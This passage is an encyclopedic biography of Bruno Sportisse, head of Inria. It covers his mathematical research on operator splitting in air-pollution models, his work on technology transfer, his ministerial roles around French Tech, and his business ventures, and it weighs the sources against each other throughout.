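# Bruno Sportisse: career from applied mathematics to chairman and CEO of Inria

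## Engineering training, the Corps des Ponts and Inria

Bruno Sportisse is a French state engineer and applied mathematician. Since June 2018 he has been chairman and CEO (in French *président-directeur général*, or PDG) of Inria, France's public research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. Earlier he researched air pollution, directed technology transfer at Inria (turning research results into products, licences, industrial partnerships or new companies), and worked in the offices of two ministers. He also spent about four years in business, first at a medical-device firm and then at a start-up.

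Nearly all the dates in this career come from official biographies that are not independent of one another. The fullest, Inria's *Bruno Sportisse*, shares whole sentences with *Bruno Sportisse appointed CEO of Inria and President of ERCIM EEIG*, a notice in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European consortium of computing and mathematics institutes. Ingénieurs et Scientifiques de France published a shorter French text, *Bruno Sportisse* (2019), for a national engineers' day. Three more biographies, also titled *Bruno Sportisse*, come from organizations that hosted him as a speaker or had him on a board: Bpifrance, the state investment bank; Artefact, a data consultancy; and the European Innovation Council, the EU body that funds risky new technology. A better source for the reappointment is Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024), a review of the institute by the French authority that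 evaluates universities and research bodies.

| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | Doctorate in applied mathematics, on high-dimensional dynamical systems | Ingénieurs et Scientifiques de France |
| 1999 | Founder of a joint laboratory of the electricity company EDF and École des Ponts | Bpifrance |
| 2003 | Co-founder, with Isabelle Herlin, of CLIME, an Inria research team | Inria |
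| 2008–2012 | Director of technology transfer and innovation at Inria | Inria |
| 2012 | Digital and innovation adviser to Geneviève Fioraso, minister of higher education and research | Inria |
| 2013 | Deputy chief of staff to Fleur Pellerin, minister delegate for the digital economy, small firms and innovation | Ingénieurs et Scientifiques de France |
| 2014 | Deputy CEO of Thuasne, a maker of medical devices | European Innovation Council |
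| 2016 | Co-founder of Skopai, an AI start-up | Inria |
| 2018 | Mission for four ministers on a European agency for breakthrough innovation | ERCIM News |
| 27 June 2018 | Chairman and CEO of Inria | ERCIM News |
| 9 October 2018 | President of ERCIM EEIG, the consortium's legal entity, for two years | ERCIM News |
| 2019–2023 | Board member of the European Innovation Council | Artefact |
| August 2023 | Second term as chairman and CEO of Inria | Hcéres |

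The table omits one early job because nobody gives its dates. Bpifrance mentions "a start in the space field" between the doctorate and the laboratory of 1999, and Artefact lists research and development for the aerospace company Aérospatiale and for EDF. If the thesis ran until 1999 and the laboratory opened the same year, the space work either lasted a few months or overlapped with the thesis.

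### Where the biographies disagree

Sportisse worked on his doctorate from 1996 to 1999 under Bernard Larrouturou. Inria's English text describes the supervisor as "Bernard Larrouturou, then Inria CEO (1996-1999)", which makes the thesis dates look like Larrouturou's term in office. In the French text the same dates follow the subject of the thesis, and Hcéres' *Bernard Larrouturou* (2021), a curriculum vitae, says Larrouturou headed Inria from 1996 to 2003. The theses Larrouturou supervised were all defended between 1988 and 1999, which also fits. The French sentence about the thesis breaks off without a main clause, and the next one starts in 2008, so the text omits all of Sportisse's air-pollution research.

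Sources differ on the position Sportisse held at Thuasne. Artefact says he was "CEO of a medium-sized medical company", without naming the company. Ingénieurs et Scientifiques de France gives his French title, *directeur général délégué*, which in a French company means an executive who assists the chief executive. Bpifrance and the European Innovation Council translate it as deputy CEO, while Inria and ERCIM News use "Executive Vice President". These five texts share so much that their agreement alone is weak evidence against Artefact's version, but the French title is the most specific one given, and it rules out "CEO".

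A decree dated 27 June 2018 appointed Sportisse chairman and CEO of Inria. According to *Inria Bruno Sportisse nouveau Pdg branché innovation start et IA*, from the regional news outlet WebTimeMedias, he took over the next day. Artefact and the European Innovation Council both give July 2018 as the appointment date.

The differences over credit are more serious. Inria says Sportisse "initiated and led" an interministerial programme that included the launch of French Tech, the government's initiative for start-ups. The European Innovation Council says he was in Pellerin's office "to design" French Tech. Bpifrance says only that he held the post when French Tech began. Bpifrance also says he created CLIME, without mentioning Herlin, and the European Innovation Council says he created Skopai, without mentioning the two co-founders Inria names, Agnès Guerraz and Eric Gaussier. A short speaker's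 note will omit co-founders first, so length probably explains those two cases. Length does not explain the differences over French Tech, because the longest text also gives him the most credit.

Both Inria and ERCIM News place his "entire scientific career" with or within Inria. The phrase needs a loose reading, because the 1999 laboratory belonged to EDF and École des Ponts. The French original, *auprès ou au sein d'Inria*, is closer to "alongside or inside", which is easier to defend.

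### École polytechnique and the Corps des Ponts

Every biography of Sportisse except Artefact's starts with École polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris that has trained technical officials for the French state since the Revolution. The usual way into the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées (literally "bridges and roads") is through this school. Students who rank high enough in their graduating class may join one of the state's technical corps. Those who choose the Corps des Ponts become civil servants and continue their training at École des Ponts, the civil engineering school. Smaller numbers enter the corps from other schools or from within the civil service.

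Only the European Innovation Council lists École des Ponts among Sportisse's schools, though members of the corps have normally studied there. None of the biographies gives his years of study. They also list a research habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, which Bpifrance and the European Innovation Council say is in geophysics.

The Corps des Ponts has three grades, engineer, chief engineer and general engineer, which belong to the person rather than the job. The biographies of 2018 and 2019 call Sportisse a "chief engineer", which is the middle grade and does not mean that he ran an engineering department. Bpifrance's later text calls him a general engineer, so he had presumably been promoted in between. In 2009 the state merged the corps with that of rural, water and forestry engineers, but Sportisse's biographers kept the old name.

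Members of the corps often move between research, government and industry, as Larrouturou did. According to Hcéres, Larrouturou started as a researcher at Inria, taught at École polytechnique and, alongside the teaching, ran a laboratory at École des Ponts from 1990 to 1996. Larrouturou then headed Inria and later the CNRS, France's largest public research body, before spending two years as vice-president for innovation at Schneider Electric, the electrical equipment group, and then holding a series of posts in and around ministries. For the Schneider job Larrouturou took *disponibilité*, a form of leave in which a civil servant gives up state pay but keeps the right to return, which makes working for a company much less risky. The state gets back people who have seen how a firm works, and firms that deal with the state benefit from employing someone who knows it from inside. Sportisse's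 path through a laboratory, two ministerial cabinets (ministers' personal staffs) and a mid-sized company looks unusual from abroad but is fairly ordinary within the corps.

According to the same curriculum vitae, Larrouturou became director general for research and innovation at the research ministry, one of Inria's two supervisors, in August 2018, two months after Sportisse's appointment. In March 2021 he took charge, part-time, of the Hcéres department that evaluates research organisations. A committee of nine experts, four of them based abroad, wrote the evaluation of Inria published in 2024. Jean Chambaz, a former president of Sorbonne Université, chaired the committee. So these connections do not prove favour, but they are a reason to read praise from this small circle with some care.

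### What Inria is

The French state created the institute in 1967, as IRIA, under the Plan Calcul, a government programme to build a French computer industry. It became a national institute in 1979, which added the N to its name. *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)* (Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2018), a government audit completed three months before Sportisse arrived, traces two aims back to the founding: excellent research and technological independence. It describes balancing them as a permanent challenge. Much of the later argument about Sportisse's leadership concerns that balance.

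The research minister and the industry minister supervise Inria. Besides research, its legal tasks include technology transfer, work on technical standards, and expert support for public policy.

Inria's basic unit is the project-team, a group of ten to twenty researchers and engineers working on one scientific programme. According to Hcéres, Inria's management creates each team for four years and may renew it for up to twelve years in total. Most teams are run jointly with a university, an engineering school or another research body, and in 2022 six were run jointly with companies. In December 2022 there were 220 project-teams across nine research centres.

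The head of Inria directs an institute where many of the scientists have another employer, because the teams are joint. At the end of 2022, 4,742 people contributed to Inria's work, of whom Inria employed 2,805 and its partners 1,937. Inria employed 716 of the 1,464 permanent researchers and lecturers in the project-teams, slightly under half, and about 40% of the 1,559 doctoral students. It spent €260 million that year.

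Lartail and colleagues report that Inria had 2,400 employees, 183 project-teams and eight centres just before Sportisse took over. The audit counts only employees, so the 2,400 should be compared with the 2,805 people on Inria's payroll. On that basis, staff grew by about 17% in under five years. The number of project-teams grew by about 20%, and a ninth centre opened in Lyon in January 2022.

### How the state appoints Inria's head

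One person both chairs Inria's board and runs the institute day to day. Under the *Code de la recherche* (2024), published by Légifrance, that person prepares and carries out the board's decisions, authorises spending, sets the internal organisation, manages the staff and chooses the deputies. The board has 20 other members. Seven represent the state, ministers designate nine from science, industry, the world of work and the users of digital technology, and the staff elect four. The chair has the casting vote in a tie. Either supervising minister can block most board decisions within fifteen days.

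The head also appoints 20 of the 40 members of the Evaluation Committee, Inria's internal body for peer review of its researchers and project-teams. Staff elect the other 20. The chair of the scientific council proposes half of the head's appointees and also proposes the committee's chair, whom the head chooses from among its members.

The route to the top post, according to Légifrance, runs as follows:

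1. The research minister publishes a call for applications in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette.
2. The two supervising ministers appoint a panel of four or six people who know Inria's fields, with equal numbers of women and men.
3. The panel interviews up to six candidates and sends the ministers a reasoned opinion on each.
4. The ministers propose a name, and a decree makes the appointment for five years, renewable once.

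The code requires a "scientific figure", so Sportisse's doctorate and habilitation helped him qualify. The code does not oblige the ministers to follow the panel. The list of candidates, their files and the panel's discussions are confidential, and nobody at Inria votes on the choice. According to ERCIM News, the President of the Republic issued the 2018 decree.

These articles took effect on 1 January 2024, after Sportisse's appointments in June 2018 and August 2023. Inria's own decree of 2 August 1985, as amended, was in force on both occasions. The *Décret no 2023-1321 du 27 décembre 2023* (2023) of the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche repealed it and moved the rules for many research bodies into the code *à droit constant*, that is, without changing their substance. The drafters could still harmonise wording and drop obsolete provisions, so a detail such as the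 make-up of the panel may have differed in 2018.

The five-year term predates Sportisse's appointment. *Antoine Petit new Chairman and CEO of Inria* (ERCIM News, 2014) reports that his predecessor was appointed for five years in September 2014. The *Décret n° 2010-1035* (Bulletin officiel des armées, 2010) sets a default term of three years for heads of state bodies and lets a body's own statutes extend it to a maximum of five. It also allows the government to dismiss a head before the term ends.

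Petit left for the CNRS before completing his five-year term, and François Sillion stood in from 22 January 2018 until Sportisse took over. If the limit of one renewal passed into the code unchanged, as the *droit constant* principle suggests, Sportisse's second term, which began in August 2023, is his last and runs until 2028.

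## Research in applied mathematics and air pollution modelling, 1996-2008

The official biographies describe Sportisse's doctorate as work on high-dimensional dynamical systems, meaning sets of equations that track many quantities, in this case mostly chemicals, as they change together. He completed the thesis at École polytechnique in April 1999. It concerns reacting flows, the simplification of models of chemical reactions, and the simulation of air pollution, and its full French title appears in *An Analysis of Operator Splitting Techniques in the Stiff Case* (Sportisse, 2000). Simplification, or "reduction", means assuming that the fastest reactions have already reached balance, which leaves fewer quantities to calculate. Sportisse and his supervisor, Larrouturou, had written a paper on the mathematics of reduction in 1997.

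The biographies don't date Sportisse's early job in the space industry, but the 2000 paper offers some evidence. He submitted it in May 1999, a month after his thesis, from an address at École des Ponts, and in it he thanks EDF and Aérospatiale for partial funding. Aérospatiale therefore paid for some of his research, whether or not it ever employed him. Bpifrance places the space work after the doctorate, but the École des Ponts address makes a separate job at that point seem unlikely.

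### Why air-quality models are stiff

An air-quality model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates the amount of each chemical in each cell over time. Wind carries the chemicals from cell to cell, turbulence mixes them, and reactions create and destroy them. Mathematicians call such a system stiff because these processes run at very different speeds. Wind takes hours to move pollution across a region, while some chemicals, such as the hydroxyl radical, react in a fraction of a second.

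Stiffness increases the computation needed to solve the equations. Explicit methods, the simplest kind, calculate the next state directly from the present one but become unstable unless each time step is about as short as the fastest reaction. Implicit methods remain stable over long steps, but they have to solve for all the unknowns together. In a hypothetical model with 50 chemicals and 100,000 cells, an implicit method would have to solve for five million linked unknowns at every step.

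Operator splitting avoids this by handling the processes one after another. Within each time step, the computer first moves the chemicals as if no reactions were happening, then runs the reactions as if the air were still. Because reactions link only the chemicals inside the same cell, the chemistry in the example breaks into 100,000 separate problems of 50 unknowns each. Modellers can also pick the best numerical method for each process. Lanser and Verwer (1999), in *Analysis of operator splitting for advection-diffusion-reaction problems from air pollution modelling*, call the technique standard practice in their field. Splitting introduces an error, because in real air the processes act at the same time and affect one another.

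### The order of the steps

Sportisse's paper in the *Journal of Computational Physics* is about the size of the splitting error when one process is stiff. It starts from the equation dz/dt = (χ/ε + T)z, where z lists the concentrations, χ/ε is the chemistry, T is the slower transport, and ε is the small ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one. For a split step of length Δt, the usual analysis gives an error of about (Tχ − χT)z·Δt²/2ε. This formula assumes steps much shorter than the fastest reaction, so it fails for the longer steps that modellers want to use. It implies that swapping the two processes changes only the sign of the error and that stiffer chemistry always makes the error larger, but in practice the order matters a great deal and the errors are often small.

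Sportisse therefore kept Δt fixed while letting ε shrink to zero, and only then let Δt shrink. When chemistry is very fast, some quantities settle almost at once into a balance that the slower quantities determine. For example, ozone reacts with nitric oxide to form nitrogen dioxide, which sunlight breaks up again, so that ozone re-forms. These reactions soon balance without changing the total of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. That total changes slowly, and together with a similar total for ozone and nitrogen dioxide, it determines the balance.

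Running the chemistry last puts the concentrations back in balance at the end of every step, as in the exact solution, while running transport last leaves them out of balance. Sportisse's main result is a proof that with chemistry last, the error of a single step shrinks like Δt², so the error over a whole run shrinks like Δt. With transport last, the error of a single step generally shrinks only like Δt, but the next round of chemistry removes most of the error in the fast chemicals before it can build up. Chemicals that take no part in the fast reactions keep their usual accuracy in either order.

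A made-up equation illustrates the effect. Let y′ = −1000y + 1, so that a fast decay competes with a constant source and y settles at 0.001. Start from that value and take one split step of length 0.1:

- If the decay comes last, the source raises y to 0.101 and the decay then removes practically all of it. The result is almost 0, an error of 0.001.
- If the source comes last, the decay empties y and the source then adds 0.1. The result is 0.1, an error of 0.099.

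The wrong order makes the error 99 times larger. Even the right order gives zero instead of the true value, but this error is only about as large as ε, and Sportisse's analysis neglects terms of that size. He also studies a variant that some air-pollution modellers already used, in which the chemistry step starts from the old concentrations and adds the effect of transport as a steady input. In this example the variant gives exactly 0.001.

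### The loss of accuracy in Strang splitting

The standard way to make splitting more accurate is a symmetric scheme that Gilbert Strang proposed in 1968. It takes half a step of one process, a full step of the other, and then another half step of the first. Normally its error is second-order, so halving the time step divides the error by four. Sportisse proves that when the stiff chemistry is in the two half steps, halving the time step generally only halves the error.

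The error arises in the middle of the step, while transport runs alone. Transport carries the concentrations away from balance and then acts on these unbalanced values, whereas in real air the chemistry would keep correcting them. If Π is the operation that restores balance and I leaves everything unchanged, the remaining error in one step is ΠT(I − Π)TΠz·Δt²/2. Second-order accuracy returns only when this term vanishes, which can happen when all the reactions are fast and turbulence mixes every chemical alike. Placing transport in the outer half-steps is worse, because the step then ends out of balance. In the made-up equation, half a step of source at each end gives 0.05, which is still 50 times the true value.

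Sportisse tested the four arrangements on a column of air about 1,200 metres high, divided into ten layers, with emissions and deposition at the ground. The simulation covered six hours of chemistry and vertical mixing. He measured the errors against a solution computed with both processes together. The table shows the relative error at the end of the run for three time-step lengths.

| Order of the processes | 90 s | 300 s | 900 s |
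|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, then mixing | 0.88% | 3.25% | 11.0% |
| Mixing, then chemistry | 0.40% | 1.25% | 3.84% |
| Strang, chemistry in the outer half-steps | 0.07% | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| Strang, mixing in the outer half-steps | 0.30% | 1.26% | 4.47% |

At steps of 900 seconds, which modellers commonly recommended, putting the chemistry last cuts the error of the simple scheme by about two-thirds. The gap is much wider over the whole six hours than at the end, with an error of 189% when mixing comes last and 5.9% when chemistry does. Strang splitting with chemistry outside is the most accurate choice at every step length, despite its lower order of accuracy. Its error grows about fivefold when the step becomes ten times longer, while the error of a true second-order method would grow a hundredfold.

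The paper concludes that the stiff process must always come last. In the 90-second column, however, Strang splitting that ends with mixing does slightly better than the simple scheme that ends with chemistry. The rule holds for long steps, which are the ones the theory covers. The proof also applies only to linear equations, and atmospheric chemistry is nonlinear, so for real pollution the rule is supported by tests like this one, which had no horizontal wind.

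Jan Verwer, of the Dutch mathematics institute CWI, deserves some of the credit. In *A note on operator splitting in a stiff linear case* (1998), he and Sportisse had already studied the order of the steps and the loss of accuracy in a simpler setting. Other mathematicians developed the subject further, including Descombes, Dumont and colleagues, who proved more error estimates for stiff problems in *On the local and global errors of splitting approximations of reaction-diffusion equations*.

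### CEREA, COMODE and CLIME

CEREA, the Centre d'enseignement et de recherche en environnement atmosphérique, is the joint laboratory of École des Ponts and EDF. Bpifrance dates it to 1999, which is too early. According to Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité Cerea* (2025), École des Ponts created the laboratory in 2003 and EDF joined in 2004. The RNSR, the national register of research units, also gives 2003. *CEREA* (2014), an evaluation by Hcéres' predecessor AERES, dates its creation by both partners to 2004.

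Around 1999, there was a small air-pollution group inside CEREVE, a water research laboratory at École des Ponts. CEREVE's *Rapport d'activité 2001* dates the group to three years earlier. The previous year's report, *Rapport d'activité 2000*, recorded the arrival of an air-pollution researcher whose task was to build up the field at the school. It does not name the researcher, but this was probably Sportisse, who appears on the staff list and taught the air-pollution course. By then the group had an association contract with EDF, under which Luc Musson-Genon, a meteorologist on secondment to the company, would work in the group half-time. Sportisse's claim to have founded the laboratory that grew out of this group is therefore credible, although that process took about five years.

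COMODE (coupling models and data in environmental science) was an Inria research action that brought together four teams: the air group at École des Ponts, Inria teams at Rocquencourt and Grenoble, and CERFACS, a computing research centre in Toulouse. They worked on air pollution, satellite data and hydrology. Inria says Sportisse coordinated the action, but CEREVE's report on it doesn't name a coordinator.

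In 2003 Sportisse and Isabelle Herlin created CLIME, an Inria project-team working on the same theme. AERES reports that CEREA had hosted the team since 2005 under an agreement between Inria and École des Ponts. In 2007 the Ter@tec computing forum introduced Sportisse as director of CEREA and coordinator of CLIME. His research habilitation in geophysics fits this move from general mathematics towards atmospheric research, but the biographies give neither its date nor the university.

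### Combining forecasts with measurements

CLIME specialised in data assimilation, which combines a model's forecast with measurements to get a better estimate than either gives alone. For example, a model might forecast a pollutant level of 60 with variance 100, while a monitoring station reads 80 with variance 25. Variance measures uncertainty, so the reading is more reliable. If the errors are independent and neither source is biased, the reading should get a weight of 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. The combined estimate is then 60 + 0.8 × (80 − 60) = 76. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20, lower than that of either source.

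A real model has far more unknowns than there are monitoring stations, so it also needs rules for how a reading in one place should change the estimate elsewhere. Stiffness makes corrections harder because the chemistry almost immediately cancels any change that puts a fast-reacting chemical out of balance. It can make more sense to correct a slower quantity or the emissions themselves. Working backwards from measurements to causes such as emissions is called inverse modelling.

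To do this efficiently, a modeller needs to know how the results respond to each input. In 2000 the air group tried Odyssée, a program that calculates these sensitivities automatically, on a chemistry model by Rafik Djouad, one of the group's doctoral students. Another student, Denis Quélo, was writing a thesis on data assimilation for air pollution. Sportisse, Herlin and six co-authors later described an application to Berlin in ERCIM News.

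### Polyphemus

Much of this research went into Polyphemus, a software system for modelling air quality. Mallet, Quélo and colleagues (2007), in *Technical Note*, describe its two kinds of model. Gaussian models use a formula for how a plume spreads from a source and suit short distances. Eulerian models divide the air into fixed cells and can cover a continent. The system handles inert tracers, radioactive material, the reactions that produce ozone, and fine particles. Its designers kept data handling, physical formulas and numerical solvers in separate layers, so a user can replace one part without rewriting the others. According to a conference abstract, *The Air Quality Modeling System Polyphemus*, they built it with data assimilation and ensemble forecasts in mind. An ensemble forecast runs several versions of a model to see how far the results differ.

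Sportisse is third of the eleven authors on the technical note, after Vivien Mallet and Quélo. All except Quélo are listed as belonging to CEREA, Inria or both. Sportisse directed CEREA and coordinated the Inria team behind the system, and his authorship shows that he also took a direct part in the work. The order of the names does not show who wrote which code, but it gives no reason to call Polyphemus mainly his work.

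Splitting also mattered in the full system. In *Investigation of some numerical issues in a chemistry-transport model* (2007), Mallet, Pourchet and colleagues, with Sportisse as fourth author, used Polyphemus to forecast ozone, mainly over Europe. They varied the numerical methods, including the type and order of splitting, and ranked the choices by their effect on the results. The method for calculating transport by wind and the length of the splitting step had the largest effects. The theory of 2000 had concentrated on the order of the processes, but a modeller setting up a European forecast also has to choose the step length carefully.

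By 2014, according to AERES, users of Polyphemus and a sister platform, Verdandi, included the Paris air-monitoring agency Airparif, the French radiation-safety institute IRSN, EDF and the oil company Total. In 2023, two decades after CEREA opened, École des Ponts ParisTech still listed Polyphemus among the laboratory's projects. Hcéres' experts warned in 2025 that CEREA had too few people to support its software and that this put the codes' long-term future at risk.

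### The conference volume and the textbook

In April 2001 CEREVE and Inria held a conference on air-pollution modelling at École des Ponts, attended by nearly 200 researchers from about twenty countries. Sportisse edited *Air Pollution Modelling and Simulation* (2002), a 65-chapter collection that appears to be the proceedings, since its title matches the conference's and CEREVE had announced that Springer would publish the papers.

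Sportisse alone wrote the textbook *Fundamentals in Air Pollution* (2010). He explains that it translates a French book from 2007 and comes mainly from his course at École des Ponts. Its six chapters cover, in order, the composition of the atmosphere; radiation; the layer of air nearest the ground; chemical reactions; particles, clouds and rain; and numerical simulation. Readers therefore learn the physics and chemistry before the methods for computing them. The book has about 70 exercises with solutions. A reviewer for the library magazine *Choice*, whom the publisher quotes, highly recommended it for advanced students and professionals. When the English edition came out, Sportisse had been running technology transfer at Inria for two years.

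## Technology transfer, ministerial offices and companies, 2008-2018

In 2008 Sportisse moved from research into management as Inria's director of technology transfer and innovation. That December he explained the institute's policy to members of parliament at a hearing on how public research reaches the economy. In the French Senate's published transcript, he describes three routes for transfer: ideas reach companies through joint research, technology through licences or new firms, and skills through researchers who join or advise companies.

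Inria's technology is mostly software, so patents matter less there than at the CNRS. For each program, Sportisse wanted his staff to compare five options: founding a company, selling a licence, writing the technology into an industrial standard, releasing it as open source, or developing it with a consortium of firms. The aim was to have the largest economic effect, even if that meant giving the program away.

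Sportisse wanted fewer, closer partnerships with large companies, mainly because they gave researchers access to good problems. Inria already had a joint laboratory with the French arm of Bell Labs and a research programme with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. The priority for technology transfer was small and medium-sized firms, which Inria found much harder to reach. Sportisse admitted that he could not really define an innovative small firm that would want to work with the institute. Inria's own spin-offs were the easiest to work with. About 100 had been created in 25 years, including 70 in the last ten and nine in 2007.

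Marc Ledoux, the CNRS's director of industrial policy, told the same hearing that French research bodies were already good at transfer and that the real weakness was innovation inside French industry. As evidence, he cited 41 start-ups at the CNRS in a year, against 23 at MIT and seven at Stanford. The comparison favours the CNRS, which is far larger than either university and had directly created only 21 of the 41. But if Ledoux was right about industry, a better transfer office at Inria could have only a limited effect.

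### Support schemes and the Carnot institute

Sportisse began reorganising his department in spring 2008. A year later, in an interview with Inria's newsletter, INédit (2009), he described several new schemes:

- An I-Lab was a joint laboratory between one Inria team and one small or medium-sized firm.
- Five national managers, each responsible for a market sector, looked for innovative firms and matched them with Inria teams. A firm in Lille could find a partner in Grenoble this way.
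- From January 2009 a monitoring committee followed transfer projects from an early stage and advised the institute on whether to support them.
- Under a pact signed on 15 December 2008, Inria, the state innovation agency Oséo and the Comité Richelieu, an association of innovative firms, would work out contracts better suited to small companies.

A club for partner firms and a programme to send researchers into industry were still in preparation. The newsletter backs up Inria's later statement that he set up many support schemes, although it is also an Inria publication.

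It also gives Antelink as an example of how slow transfer could be. The company was to be based on software from Inria and Université Paris Diderot that analysed how programmers had built a new version of a program. Its founders spent nearly two years on prototypes, tests with possible customers and a business model before setting it up.

The 2008 spin-off figures describe what Sportisse inherited, so they cannot measure the effect of these schemes. The same applies to most of the praise in the external evaluation of INRIA (2008), which found that the research centres had successfully covered the whole chain from basic research to transfer. Sportisse had been in the job for less than a year when the evaluation committee met, in the same week as the parliamentary hearing.

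Bpifrance adds that he was the first director of the Carnot Inria Institute. The French state awards the Carnot label to public research organisations that do a lot of work with companies, and tops up their budgets according to their contract income. The organisations spend the extra money on research that keeps their expertise up to date. The label goes to existing organisations, so Inria did not have to open a new laboratory to receive it.

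### Advising two ministers

Sportisse joined Geneviève Fioraso's office in 2012 as digital and innovation adviser. On 7 November the government announced 15 measures to improve transfer from public research. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research presented them as a joint policy of Fioraso, the industry minister and Fleur Pellerin. A law of 22 July 2013 then made transfer one of the missions of public higher education and research (Société informatique de France, 2014). At Inria, transfer already had the same standing as research. An innovation adviser would normally have worked on both the measures and the law, but it is unclear how much Sportisse contributed.

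Some researchers disliked this policy. The union SNCS complained that President François Hollande and Fioraso were encouraging unlimited partnerships with industry and promoting innovation and entrepreneurship "from nursery school to university", a phrase the government used in its own publicity.

In 2013 Sportisse moved to Pellerin's office as deputy chief of staff. People in this post usually coordinate the minister's other advisers and negotiate with other ministries.

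### The New Deal for Innovation

In April 2013 the prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, asked Pellerin to prepare an innovation plan with Fioraso and the industry minister, Arnaud Montebourg. Ayrault announced the plan, *Une nouvelle donne pour l'innovation*, in Saint-Étienne on 4 November. Pellerin presented the details the next day in a speech at the economy ministry, also titled *Une nouvelle donne pour l'innovation* (Pellerin, 2013). The Préfecture du Val-d'Oise (2013), a local office of the state, credited Pellerin and Fioraso with preparing the plan.

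*Une nouvelle donne pour l'innovation*, the government's detailed list of actions, begins by noting that France was one of the world's largest producers of scientific papers but ranked only 11th in Europe and 16th in the world for innovation in international rankings. The document attributes this gap to policies that ministries coordinated badly and seldom evaluated, and argues that new funding was not the main need. Pellerin accordingly warned the audience not to expect a plan with billions of euros.

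The French government's press kit *Une nouvelle donne pour l'innovation* (2013) lists 39 numbered actions: eight on organising and evaluating policy, six on entrepreneurial culture, nine on transfer and 16 on company growth. The advertised total of 40 apparently includes a new national innovation fund. The press kit gives sums for only a few items.

| Item | Money |
|---|---|
| Fund of funds managed by Bpifrance | €600 million |
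| Large Venture, a Bpifrance fund for growing companies | €500 million |
| State fund for intellectual property, with support for work on standards | €100 million |
| Projects to encourage entrepreneurship and innovation | €20 million |
| Grants for new entrepreneurs | €10 million a year |

These amounts can't be added into a single budget, because they mix investments with grants and Bpifrance had already launched Large Venture. The Société informatique de France also lists €150 million for the Carnot institutes and €20 million a year for 100 joint laboratories between public research and companies. Sportisse had directed one of the Carnot institutes that stood to benefit.

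### French Tech

French Tech began as a plan for a single district. In October 2012 Pellerin proposed making Paris a digital capital to compete with London's Tech City, according to Ezratty's *Comment faire évoluer la French Tech ?* (2018). Within months this became a national plan for "digital districts", which Hollande endorsed in a speech in January 2013. The Caisse des Dépôts, the state's long-term investment institution, then studied how they might work. The French Ministry of the Economy (2014) dates the Caisse's report to the end of June 2013, while Ezratty dates it to late July.

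Pellerin launched the scheme on 27 November 2013 under its new name, French Tech. It had three parts:

1. The state would award a label to cities where entrepreneurs, investors, universities and local authorities worked together to help start-ups grow. The French government (2014) opened applications on 29 January 2014.
2. A €200 million fund would invest in private accelerators, which offer young companies advice, contacts and sometimes capital.
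3. Another €15 million would promote French start-ups abroad.

Olivier Ezratty, a technology consultant whom the Caisse des Dépôts had consulted, wrote about the launch the next day in *Les recettes de la French Tech* (Ezratty, 2013). He preferred backing accelerators to direct state investment in start-ups, but thought the €15 million small by comparison. He estimated that the fund would provide each district with €1–5 million a year if the state spread it over about 15 districts and five years.

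The French Ministry of the Economy did not invite accelerators to apply for the funding until 9 December 2014. By then Axelle Lemaire had taken over the digital portfolio from Pellerin, and Sportisse had left to work in industry.

The French Tech Mission, a small team in the economy ministry, ran the scheme. In July 2014 its director, David Monteau, testified under oath to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur l'exil des forces vives de France* (2014), a parliamentary inquiry into why talented people were leaving the country. One member, Claude Sturni, asked whether celebrating French founders in Silicon Valley would encourage more people to leave, but Monteau's reply did not address this. Another member, Claudine Schmid, later asked why companies left. Monteau said they went mainly because their market was elsewhere, and that this was not a problem if they kept their decision-making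 and research in France.

### Who initiated and led the programme

Both Inria and ERCIM News say that Sportisse "initiated and led" the New Deal, including the launch of French Tech. "Initiated" is hard to reconcile with the dates. Ayrault commissioned the plan and set its four themes in a speech on 11 April 2013. According to the French government, the plan drew largely on two earlier reports, one by Jean-Luc Beylat and Pierre Tambourin and the other by a commission under Anne Lauvergeon. Pellerin proposed the Paris digital district in 2012, the year Sportisse became an adviser to a different minister. French Tech was not one of the plan's numbered actions. The press kit treats the digital districts as a related project in which the government would first test its new support for start-ups.

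"Led" is more believable. Neither Pellerin's speech nor the press kit mentions Sportisse, but ministers normally present their advisers' work as their own, so the omission proves little. But the press kit divides transfer into people, shared knowledge and technology, almost exactly as Sportisse had in 2008, and the plan's joint laboratories with small firms closely resemble his I-Labs. Someone familiar with Inria's transfer policy probably helped write the plan, and Sportisse is the obvious candidate.

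Monteau is another possibility. In 2009 he worked in Sportisse's department at Inria, where he dealt with regional industry clusters. A presentation by CVSTENE (2012), a consortium for digital technology transfer, shows that he had Sportisse's old job by December 2012. Less than a year later he was running the French Tech team. It would have been natural for Sportisse to recommend him, though there is no direct evidence that he did.

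Accounts of French Tech give most of the credit to people other than Sportisse. Ezratty names Monteau and Philippe Dewost of the Caisse des Dépôts, but not Sportisse. Dewost led the work on the specifications, and Pellerin mentioned him at the launch. Monteau told the Assemblée nationale that Pellerin had launched the mission. La French Tech's own history also credits Pellerin, but its date of January 2013 is probably too early, since Monteau said in July 2014 that the brand had not existed nine months before.

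Ezratty also says that the government deliberately kept graduates of École polytechnique and members of the state corps out of the French Tech team, so that the traditional administration could not take it over. Sportisse belonged to both groups, but he worked in the minister's office, not on the team. Bpifrance's modest claim that he was Pellerin's deputy chief of staff when French Tech began fits this evidence best. He did not start the New Deal, but he may well have coordinated it from that position.

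### Thuasne and Skopai

In 2014 Sportisse became deputy CEO of Thuasne, a mid-sized maker of medical devices. The New Deal had identified a shortage of mid-sized companies as a French weakness. According to the French government, France had half as many firms with 250 to 2,000 employees as Germany, although its population was 78% as large. Inria, ERCIM News and Bpifrance say that he began Thuasne's digital transformation, but they do not explain what changed at the company, and the claim appears only in official biographies.

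Sportisse founded Skopai in 2016 with Agnès Guerraz and Eric Gaussier. The start-up came out of LIG, the computer science laboratory of Université Grenoble Alpes. Inria describes it as a financial technology company that combined artificial intelligence with natural language processing (software that analyses human language). The biographies do not identify a product or any customers, and they do not follow the firm after he left for Inria, so they do not establish whether it succeeded. Artefact also lists him as its CEO, which is plausible, although the same text overstates his title at Thuasne.

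These four years still helped his reputation. When he took over Inria, WebTimeMedias noted that he knew the business world and that people often criticise researchers for not knowing it well enough.

### The European innovation agency

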